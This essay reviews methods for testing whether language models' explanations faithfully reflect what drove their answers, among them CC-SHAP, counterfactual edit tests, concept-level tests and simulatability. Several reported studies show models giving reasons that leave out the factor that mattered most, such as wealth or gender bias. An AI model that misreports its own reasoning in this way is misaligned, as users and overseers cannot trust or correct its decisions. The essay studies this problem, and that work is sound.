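For example, an application might have only three tokens: debt, income and age. The researcher hides some of them and records how likely the model is to refuse the application.

| What the model sees | Probability of refusal |
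|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| Age | 45% |
| Income | 50% |
| Debt | 65% |
| Income and age | 55% |
| Debt and age | 70% |
| Debt and income | 85% |
| Debt, income and age | 90% |

The token "debt" adds 35 percentage points if "income" is added before it and 25 if not. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders in which the three tokens can be added, which is 30 points. The Shapley values of "income" and "age" are 15 and 5 points, and the three values sum to the full rise from 40% to 90%.

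For an input of *N* tokens, the Shapley value of token *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ val(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − val(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of tokens that leaves out *j*, and val(*S*) is the probability of the output when the model sees only the tokens in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *j*. (The formula in the paper omits a division by *N*, which doesn't affect CC-SHAP because the next step rescales the values anyway.)

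An input of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to try, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of roughly twice as many subsets as there are tokens.

### From contributions to a score

The raw values for an answer and an explanation aren't comparable, because they depend on how probable each output was to begin with. CC-SHAP therefore divides each value by the total size of all the values, ignoring their signs:

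*r*ⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

Debt, income and age then have contribution ratios of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A token that makes the output less likely has a negative ratio.

An explanation has many tokens, and each has its own set of ratios. Suppose the explanation is two tokens long, with ratios of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) for one and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for the other. CC-SHAP averages them to get (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The score is one minus the cosine distance between the answer's ratios and this average, which is the same as their cosine similarity:

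CC-SHAP = (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (√0.46 × √0.38) = 0.26 / 0.418 ≈ 0.62

The answer depended mostly on debt and the explanation mostly on age, yet a cosine of 0.62 looks like moderate agreement. An explanation that drew equally on all three tokens would score 0.85. When most contributions are positive, the cosine will be well above zero even for a poor match, so it needs a baseline, as the overlap between two lists does.

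The averaging also gives every token of the explanation the same weight. A word like "because" may depend almost entirely on the explanation's earlier words and hardly at all on the application. Rescaling would then inflate the application's tiny contributions. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for such tokens and say these tokens were very rare.

### Scores on older and newer models

The original study tested 11 open models from 2023 or earlier, including versions of LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon, on 100 examples from each of five tasks. Mean scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35 on the three tasks in the paper's main table and went as low as −0.37 on the other two.

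The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral, which have extra training in following instructions, usually scored higher than the base versions. When Mistral-7B judged pairs of sentences and then explained its judgements, the mean score was −0.08 for the base version and 0.18 for the chat version. Falcon showed no clear pattern, and scores showed no trend with model size between 7 and 40 billion parameters. GPT-2, a 2019 model, had the highest score, 0.35, but got only 49% of the answers right on a task where guessing would get 50%.

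More recent studies report much higher scores. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) calculated CC-SHAP for six open models from 2024 that reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Relation between two sentences | Health fact-checking | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
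| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to give more faithful explanations. The largest Qwen model has the highest CC-SHAP score in its family on all three tasks, but the larger Llama model scores no higher than the smaller one on any of them. Llama 3-8B scored 0.74 on the sentence pairs but chose the correct label out of three only 35% of the time. A model can explain wrong answers faithfully, so a high score doesn't require much understanding of the task.

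The study mainly examined quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization lowered CC-SHAP by only 0.05 on average. However, the CC-SHAP score of one 4-bit version of Llama 3-70B fell from 0.74 to 0.28 on the sentence pairs, although its accuracy rose from 60% to 62%.

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024), Google's Gemma 2 models scored between 0.15 and 0.98 for explanations written after the answer. The chat models' advantage over the base models largely disappeared. At 9 billion parameters, the chat version scored higher than the base version on all three tasks, but at 27 billion it scored lower on all three.

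Neither study reran the older models, so some of the rise since 2023 could reflect differences in prompts, tasks or software rather than progress. All these models are also far behind today's leading systems.

### Costs and stability

CC-SHAP doesn't need edited questions, so researchers don't have to worry about whether an edit makes sense or had any effect on the model. It works whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank ran their tests three times on seven models and found that CC-SHAP's results varied much less between runs than those of tests based on edits.

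They attribute this to the contributions staying almost the same even when the model wrote a different explanation. But if two explanations give different reasons and get nearly the same score, we can't tell from the score which is more faithful. The score may mostly reflect how the model reads that kind of question.

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so 100 examples take nearly seven hours. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) left it out of the experiments on model size because it was too slow. CC-SHAP also requires the probability of each output token, which companies often don't provide for models that run on their own servers.

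### Other ways of measuring the contributions

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, replaced SHAP with two attribution methods that need less compute, LIME and layer integrated gradients. Layer integrated gradients estimates how sensitive the output is to each token as the input changes from a blank version to the real one. Using less compute allowed them to score about 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 answers by two small Llama models. They also used these explanations as training data to raise the models' scores.

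They sampled five explanations for each answer and compared the lowest, average and highest scores. The results for Llama 3.1-8B on common-sense questions show how much the choice of similarity measure matters:

| Attribution method | Similarity measure | Lowest of five | Average | Highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Cosine | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Spearman | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
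| Layer integrated gradients | Cosine | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Layer integrated gradients | Spearman | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The five explanations have nearly the same cosine similarity scores, but their scores differ more on Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the order of the words by importance. Admoni and colleagues therefore prefer Spearman's coefficient. In one of their examples, a model answered "windy" to a question about sails. The explanation that wind fills the sails had the highest Spearman score, 0.25, and the one that focused on calm seas had the lowest, 0.08.

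A wide spread doesn't necessarily mean the measure is better, though. LIME estimated the contributions from 500 random alterations of each input, so noise alone would put some distance between the highest and lowest of the five scores. Spearman's coefficient also counts the order of words that hardly affected either output.

These cosines are also far below the 0.95 that Wang and colleagues report for Llama 3-8B on the same common-sense questions. The models are closely related, but Admoni and colleagues used different attribution methods, ignored punctuation and formatting, and asked for the explanation after the answer. Scores from different set-ups aren't comparable. In Admoni and colleagues' set-up, average scores for right and wrong answers never differed by more than about 0.01.

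Yeo and colleagues object to SHAP itself because it hides random words, which produces garbled inputs unlike anything in a model's training. The model's reaction to these inputs may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text. They tested this with pairs of statements that differed by only a few words, one sensible and the other defying common sense. For the sensible versions, SHAP gave the changed words more weight than the rest in only 12% of cases.

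Their alternative, Causal Faithfulness, uses activation patching. The researchers replace a few words so that the answer should change, then put back the original activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text) one at a time, for each token and layer. The more this restores the original output, the more that activation contributed to it. They do this for both the answer and the explanation, then compare the two sets of results using cosine similarity.

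Activation patching gave the changed words more weight than the rest in nearly 95% of cases. But this comparison favours activation patching, which works by changing those words and so would be expected to find large effects there.

The two measures can also give very different results. The smallest Gemma base model's explanations of common-sense judgements scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on Causal Faithfulness. On another task, the 2-billion-parameter chat model scored far higher than the 27-billion one on CC-SHAP (0.74 against 0.15) but lower on Causal Faithfulness (0.25 against 0.37).

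### Must a faithful explanation use the same words?

Parcalabescu and Frank hold that an explanation is faithful only if the parts of the input contribute to it in much the same way as they contribute to the answer. This is plausible for an explanation that only names the main cause, since a model that refuses a loan because of debt has to draw on the debt information to name it as the reason.

A good explanation often draws on parts of the input that had little effect on the answer. Suppose the contributions to a refusal were 0.8 for debt and 0.1 each for income and age. The model accurately explains that the income was high enough and that the debt alone led to the refusal. It has to use the income to write this, so the contributions to the explanation might be 0.4 for debt, 0.5 for income and 0.1 for age. The score would be 0.72. The explanation would probably have scored higher if it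 had left out the remark about income.

Some input words affect an explanation only because the model repeats them. For example, an explanation that begins with the applicant's name depends on the name at that point, even if the name had no effect on the decision. Something similar may happen with pictures. In later work on models that process images and text, Parcalabescu and Frank found lower self-consistency than in text-only models, because the image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers. They treat this as inconsistency, but describing a picture may take more visual detail than answering a question about it.

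Unfaithful explanations can also match by accident. Suppose the applicant's zip code led to the refusal, and the model writes, "The zip code played no part in this decision." The zip code contributes heavily to that sentence, just as it did to the refusal, so the false denial could get a high score. Shapley values measure what made the words of the explanation likely, not whether they are true.

A match can also hide a difference in how the model used a word. If the model misread the debt when refusing the loan but read it correctly when explaining the refusal, the debt would contribute most to both the answer and the explanation, yet the explanation would omit the misreading. Yeo and colleagues defend their own measure with a related argument, that contributions from the input show which features matter but not how the model processes them.

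An explanation written after the answer can match it by accident in another way. By then the answer is part of the model's input, and the word "refused" may influence the model's reasons more than anything in the application does. CC-SHAP leaves out this influence because it compares only the contributions of tokens in the original input. If the model invents a reason to fit the refusal and bases it on the most prominent figure in the application, that figure may well have influenced the decision too.

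Swapping the decision, as in the loan version of Shkolnikov's experiment, would help show how much of a score comes from such prominent words. If an explanation of an approval the model never gave matches the contributions to its refusal as closely as the original explanation does, the original score is poor evidence that the original explanation describes the refusal. There is already some evidence that the score is unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava edited models so that one of two explanations was known to be faithful, CC-SHAP scored that explanation higher in 32% to 94% of pairs, depending on the task and the model.

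## Does changing the factors a model names change its choice?

CC-SHAP measures which words an explanation depended on, so a false statement about the right words can score well. A more direct check is to change the factor given in the explanation. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan is the applicant's debt, a researcher can lower the debt, keep everything else the same and see whether the model still refuses.

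### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues used a variant of this check. They inserted new words into an input until the model changed its answer, then looked for those words in the model's new explanation. If the words were missing, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit." The model labelled the pair neutral and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to contradiction, which makes sense because the suit was black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person," didn't mention the suit's colour.

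The tests covered several versions of T5-base, a small and now very old model, on three datasets. The researchers inserted words proposed by a second network, as well as random adjectives and adverbs. Together, the two methods changed the answer in 57% to 67% of cases. In 49% to 88% of those, the researchers found an explanation that left out the inserted words.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. The researchers tried up to 16 insertions of each kind per case, and more attempts would probably have exposed more failures. They also judged the explanation of the edited case, and *Walk the Talk?* points out that the explanation of the original case may be better or worse.

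### Why mentioning everything earns no credit

A model can pass this test by repeating its whole input as its explanation, since the explanation will then always include the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024. They also noted that a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the model's choice and so count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not count.

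Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), measures influence by the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before the edit, *P*, and after it, *Q*:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

If an edit lowers the probability of refusal from 90% to 60% and raises the probability of approval from 10% to 40%, the distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. CCT is the correlation, over many edits, between this distance and whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

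The two tests can disagree about which explanations are better. Llama 2 70B's explanations left out 24% of the inserted words that had changed its answer on common-sense questions, and 29% on pairs of sentences. The common-sense explanations look slightly better by this measure, but their CCT was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. They repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had mattered.

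Like CC-SHAP, CCT works only when the model's output probabilities are available. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore proposed a simpler version, Phi-CCT, which records only whether the answer changed. Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits:

| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit changes the answer | 20 | 10 |
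| Edit doesn't change the answer | 20 | 50 |

Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes-or-no outcomes:

φ = (20 × 50 − 10 × 20) / √(30 × 70 × 40 × 60) = 800 / 2,245 ≈ 0.36

The original test uses only the top row, where the explanations mention 20 of the 30 influential edits, or 67%. Suppose the model mentions 90% of all edits, regardless of their influence. The top row becomes 27 and 3, and the bottom row becomes 63 and 7. The score on the original test rises to 90%, but the numerator of φ is 27 × 7 − 3 × 63, which is 0. If the model mentions all 100 edits, φ is undefined, because a correlation requires both quantities to vary. φ is positive only if the model mentions influential edits more often than the others. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) have since used agreement between influence and mention as a training reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

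Phi-CCT depends on the share of edits that are influential. Suppose the researcher increases the number of edits without influence from 70 to 700, and the model still mentions two in seven of them. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, but φ falls from 0.36 to 0.16. Random insertions rarely change an answer, and on one dataset only 1.4% of them changed Qwen 2.5 72B's choice. When influential edits are this rare, needless mentions lower the score more than omissions do, so short explanations have an advantage.

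Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, F-AUROC. They ran instruction-tuned models in five settings. Four asked for explanations of a particular length, from very concise to very comprehensive, and the fifth didn't specify a length. For each setting, they calculated the shares of influential and uninfluential edits that the explanations mentioned. F-AUROC is the area under the curve through these pairs of shares, and it runs from 0.5 (no relation) to 1. With only the one setting in the example, it would be (1 + 0.67 − 0.29) / 2, or 0.69, whether there were 70 uninfluential edits or 700.

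Within each family of these instruction-following models, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar trend when models wrote their own edits to reverse their choices. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

Both results can be explained without assuming that models know their own reasons. On common-sense tasks, a capable model probably reaches its answer as a person would expect, so a plausible explanation will usually also be faithful. Siegel and colleagues make this point about their own results and warn that the trend might not hold when a model has something to conceal. Similarly, a model that can identify the right answer can often edit the question to make another answer right.

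It is also debatable what an explanation should say about a strange edit. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. It was 99.8% confident that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it was 94% confident that he was outdoors and explained that sweeping the ground implies this. Siegel and colleagues count the explanation as unfaithful because it omits "greyish". But the word may have led the model to infer this from the sweeping, in which case the explanation correctly reported the inference. Atanasova and colleagues had anticipated such indirect effects, but assumed they were rare and argued that explanations should mention the edit anyway. Their argument is reasonable if the reader wants to know why the answer changed, but less so if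 the reader wants to know how the model reached the new one.

The word matching is crude as well. It misses synonyms, and it accepts "this detail is irrelevant" as a mention.

### Changing a concept

People usually want to know about broader factors than single adjectives, such as whether an applicant's gender affected a hiring decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

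The paper's method has a second language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the average, over its edited versions, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers after the edit, *P*′, and before it, *P*:

D(*P*′ ‖ *P*) = Σ *P*′(*y*) log [*P*′(*y*) / *P*(*y*)]

A concept's effect is 0 if editing the concept doesn't change the model's answers, and it grows as the answers before and after the edit differ more. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's effect and the share of explanations that cite it as an influence.

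GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, answered 30 questions about social stereotypes, with 50 responses to each question. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man wanted someone to help him measure, and the rich man was making sure the oven was hot enough. The model had to say which man was "generally incompetent" or answer "undetermined".

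| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Cited by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answer, and never cited their wealth, which affected it most. The correlation across the three concepts is −0.50. A correlation based on three points is unreliable, so the researchers used a statistical model that also draws on the other questions, which gave −0.34.

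The edits showed two patterns that also appeared in other questions. Both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question and gave its ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, which left the question at least as ambiguous, both models often picked the man asking for help. The researchers attribute this to safety training that discourages judgements about social groups. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that mentioning wealth mattered.

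The other pattern was bias. Both GPT models were more likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was rich, and for GPT-3.5 the probability more than doubled. Neither model's explanations gave the difference in wealth as a reason. GPT-3.5 still scored 0.72 on this question because its explanations cited the concept that most affected its choice. A model can therefore score well even when its explanations omit a factor that a user would care about.

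Over all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty intervals overlap so much (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o) that the ranking means little.

Scores were lower on 30 questions from medical licensing exams: 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one case, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude never cited it. It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10), so a doctor checking the answer against those reasons would have missed the factor that affected it most.

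The method can miss the influence of related concepts. If one detail in a case implies another, deleting only one of them may not change the model's choice, even when the model relied on both. The method also depends on GPT-4o, which rewrote the questions and judged which concepts the explanations cited, including explanations it had written itself.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies a similar idea to hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It looks for concepts that significantly affect a model's decisions but are largely absent from its explanations. Summarizing work on these kinds of decisions, Siegel and colleagues list familiar biases such as gender and race, and less obvious ones such as Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing.

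### Necessary and sufficient factors

Changing a factor shows whether the choice depended on it, given everything else in the case. This test can miss a real reason. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a large debt or a low income, and an applicant has both. Lowering the debt won't reverse the refusal, because the low income is enough on its own. The debt is sufficient for the refusal but not necessary. If the model instead refuses only people who have both problems, the debt is necessary but not sufficient.

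Pawar and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency in their study of financial advisors, using 100 invented clients. To measure necessity, they changed one field of a client's profile to the most different valid value, ran the edited profile three times and recorded how often the model recommended a different advisor. To measure sufficiency, they kept one field, replaced the other 17 with "[UNKNOWN]" and recorded how often the model still recommended the original advisor.

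For the task of rating risky prompts from 1 to 5, the researchers wrote 100 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. They deleted one risky passage to test necessity and all the others to test sufficiency. Any change in the rating counted, even by one point.

They then correlated the order in which each model listed its three factors with the factors' measured scores. Random orderings would average 0, and a perfect ordering would score 1.

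| Model | Advisors: necessity | Advisors: sufficiency | Prompt risk: necessity | Prompt risk: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
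| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

Four of the paper's eight models are GPT-5.4 at different settings. Counting GPT-5.4 once would lower the average for advisor sufficiency to 0.304 and change the other averages by little more than 0.01.

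The order of the factors therefore carries some information, but not much. In most cases, no explanation could match both criteria perfectly, because the two often rank factors differently. In the advisor task, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. The models were told in the prompt to consider both criteria, but not how to combine them.

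### Stronger factors that the models left out

A model can list factors in the right order and still omit one that matters more than a factor it lists. In 57.6% of the advisor cases, at least one uncited field had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three cited fields. For sufficiency, the figure was 58.1%. The rates for prompt risk were lower, at 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency.

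The lower rates don't show that the models explained their risk ratings better. If a prompt contains three risk categories and the model cites all three, it can't have omitted a stronger one. If the prompt contains four and the model cites three at random, the omitted category will outscore the weakest cited one three-quarters of the time, assuming no ties. Three random picks from 18 fields would almost always miss a stronger field, so 57.6% is far better than guessing.

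The comparison is also biased against the models. Each score comes from only three runs, so it can take only four values and depends heavily on chance. The researchers compared the weakest of three cited fields with the best of 15 uncited ones, and the highest of 15 noisy scores will usually be too high. They could have corrected for this by picking the best uncited field with one set of runs and scoring it with another.

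Even so, some of the gaps are large. The best uncited field had an average necessity score of 0.698, compared with 0.731 for the first cited field, 0.583 for the second and 0.482 for the third. Its average sufficiency score was higher than that of any of the three cited fields. On average, the three cited fields scored about the same as the three best uncited ones, with 0.584 against 0.561 for necessity and 0.264 against 0.261 for sufficiency.

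The models did much better at identifying which fields matter in general. Across the 18 fields, the correlation between how often the models cited a field and its average necessity was 0.903. Financial goals, age and investible assets ranked high on both. But a model could produce a high correlation by citing the same sensible fields for nearly every client, regardless of what drove each recommendation. In the prompt task, the correlation was 0.690. The models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings.

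More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose better factors. Without reasoning, it omitted a field with a higher sufficiency score for 76% of clients. This fell to 60%, 48% and 40% as reasoning effort increased. The order of the cited factors improved less steadily, and it agreed less with necessity at high effort than at medium effort. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted stronger fields less often than Sonnet 5, but Sonnet put the fields it cited in a better order.

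Pawar and colleagues also tried four prompts that told the models to construct or check their explanations differently, for example by imagining changes to the case or by criticising and revising a first draft. None consistently improved agreement with necessity.

### Repeatable lists and shared lists

Fixing the factor names made the models' lists much more repeatable in the prompt task, as it had in the advisor task. Positional instability fell from 0.858 to 0.240. Greater repeatability is not evidence of faithfulness, as Pawar and colleagues acknowledge. A model can use the same names every time and still leave out the factor that mattered most.

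Agreement between models is no better evidence here. The overlap of 0.729 for prompt risk is below the 0.75 expected by chance with four categories. Chance overlap is even higher when a prompt contains only three, because models that cite only those three must produce identical lists. The overlap may be below chance because the models sometimes cited a category that wasn't in the prompt.

That comparison assumes the score is the share of the three factors that two lists have in common, but the paper gives no formula. If the score is Jaccard similarity, random lists would average 0.625 for prompts with four categories and 1 for prompts with three, so they would average 0.729 overall if about 28% of the prompts had three categories. Under either formula, the figure can't show that the models agreed about what drove the ratings.

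For advisors, the overlap of 0.676 is far above chance, but it could come from shared ideas about financial advice. The four GPT-5.4 settings had an overlap of 0.827, yet they omitted a more sufficient field for 40% to 76% of clients, depending on the setting.

### How much depends on the edit

A necessity score depends on how a factor is changed as well as on which factor it is. On Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Pawar and colleagues compared replacing a field's value with the most different valid value against blanking the field. Replacing the value changed the recommendation in 61.5% of runs for the first cited field, 43.8% for the second and 32.2% for the third. Blanking changed it in 53.1%, 33.5% and 25.4%. Both methods had less effect on fields cited later, but blanking changed the recommendation less often for all three.

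In the prompt task, the researchers also replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, such as one jailbreak attempt with another. The rating still changed in about 31% of runs for the first cited category, 33% for the second and 31% for the third. Because the category stayed the same, these changes must have come from the passage's wording or severity, or from variation between runs. The necessity scores don't subtract these effects, so part of a category's score may have little to do with the category.

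Sufficiency tests raise a different problem, because a client profile with 17 unknown fields is nothing like a normal one. The model may react to the missing information or fall back on a default advisor. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, prove that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on the distribution of inputs used to test it. They argue that researchers must state that distribution, and propose having the model generate the alternative inputs. Similarly, Hong and Roth found that how much explanations helped observers predict a model's choices depended strongly on the method used to write the test questions.

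Other researchers can't rerun the BNY tests with different edits, because the bank hasn't released the client records or the prompts. The bank says they draw on proprietary evaluation schemas and include potentially sensitive or harmful material. But the paper describes the fields, the instructions to the models and the editing rules, so another team could build a similar test with its own data.

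## Does a model explain itself better than another model would?

Someone who knows why a bank refused one applicant should be better at guessing how it will treat the next. Researchers can test explanations of a target model's choice the same way, by measuring how well they help an observer predict its choice in another case. This property is called simulatability, and researchers can measure it without deciding in advance which factor to edit. If another model's explanation of the same choice helps the observer just as much, the test gives no evidence that the target model has special knowledge of its own reasons.

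### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives as its reason that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the observer, even though both answers are right.

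For each explanation, a language model wrote a set of follow-up questions. Human observers then decided what answer the explanation implied for each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. Precision is the share of the remaining questions, *C*\*, where the implied answer *h*(*x*′) matches the model's actual answer *o*(*x*′):

precision = (number of questions *x*′ in *C*\* with *h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)) / |*C*\*|

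An explanation can be precise but apply to very few cases, so Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*\*. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to more varied questions.

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's precision was 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. It then said pork belly was not hard to find there.

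Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility, with a correlation of about 0.02. By comparison, different people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.38. Each precision score was noisy because it came from only a few questions, which would weaken any correlation, but a strong relationship would probably still have been visible.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because an observer might predict many yes-or-no answers correctly without any explanation. When Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the measure can detect very bad explanations, but not how much the ordinary explanations helped.

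The test also partly measures whether the observer's factual knowledge matches the model's, because observers had to fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. If a model writes that omnivores can use chopsticks, an observer who knows that pigs are omnivores should expect it to answer that pigs can. But a model that wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores could answer no without contradicting its explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a similar problem. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, so the observer has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

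### Measuring what the explanation adds

The same 2026 paper introduces a measure with a baseline. The observer, called the predictor, first sees the original case, the target model's answer and a new case, and predicts the answer to the new case. It then predicts again with the explanation. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible:

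NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.33. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, the NSG is −0.20. The NSG is the net share of errors that the explanations remove. In 100 predictions with 30 errors, explanations that corrected 15 errors and caused 5 new ones would also score 0.33.

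The researchers tested 18 models, including some of the leading models of January 2026, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no predictions about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank customers and employees who might leave their jobs. In a seventh dataset, they chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable car crash. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, and five language models served as predictors.

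In the six datasets about people, both cases in a pair came from real or realistic records and differed in at most two features. This avoids some of the impossible cases that single-factor edits create, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Pairs that differ in two features also test whether an explanation accounts for how factors combine.

All 18 models' explanations helped on average. The table shows a selection.

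| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score slightly and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the reasoning traces did. The relevant reasons may have been harder to find in the traces, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations.

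NSG varied widely between tasks, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the crash dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores, so predictors would have done better without those models' explanations. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

The scores also depend on which model is predicting. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate predictor without explanations, at 79.4%, and explanations raised its accuracy by 4.8 points. Qwen 3 32B started at 65.0% and gained 11.9 points. Explanations helped partly because the predictors expected too many changes. When the target model gave the same answer to both cases, Qwen wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. The researchers think the explanations correct a bias in the predictor. However, an explanation could correct that bias just by making the original answer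 look well supported, even if the reasons it gives aren't the target model's real reasons.

### How high could the score go?

No explanation can make a model fully predictable if its answers vary at random. To estimate this limit, the researchers had two models answer every new case many times, then scored a hypothetical predictor that always knew each model's most common answer. This predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so random variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

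Unfaithfulness accounts for only part of the rest. Suppose a model refuses a loan and correctly explains that the applicant's debt was too high. If the next applicant has less debt and a lower income, the explanation doesn't show what the model will do, because it left out a rule about income that didn't affect the first decision. Predictors can also misapply a good explanation.

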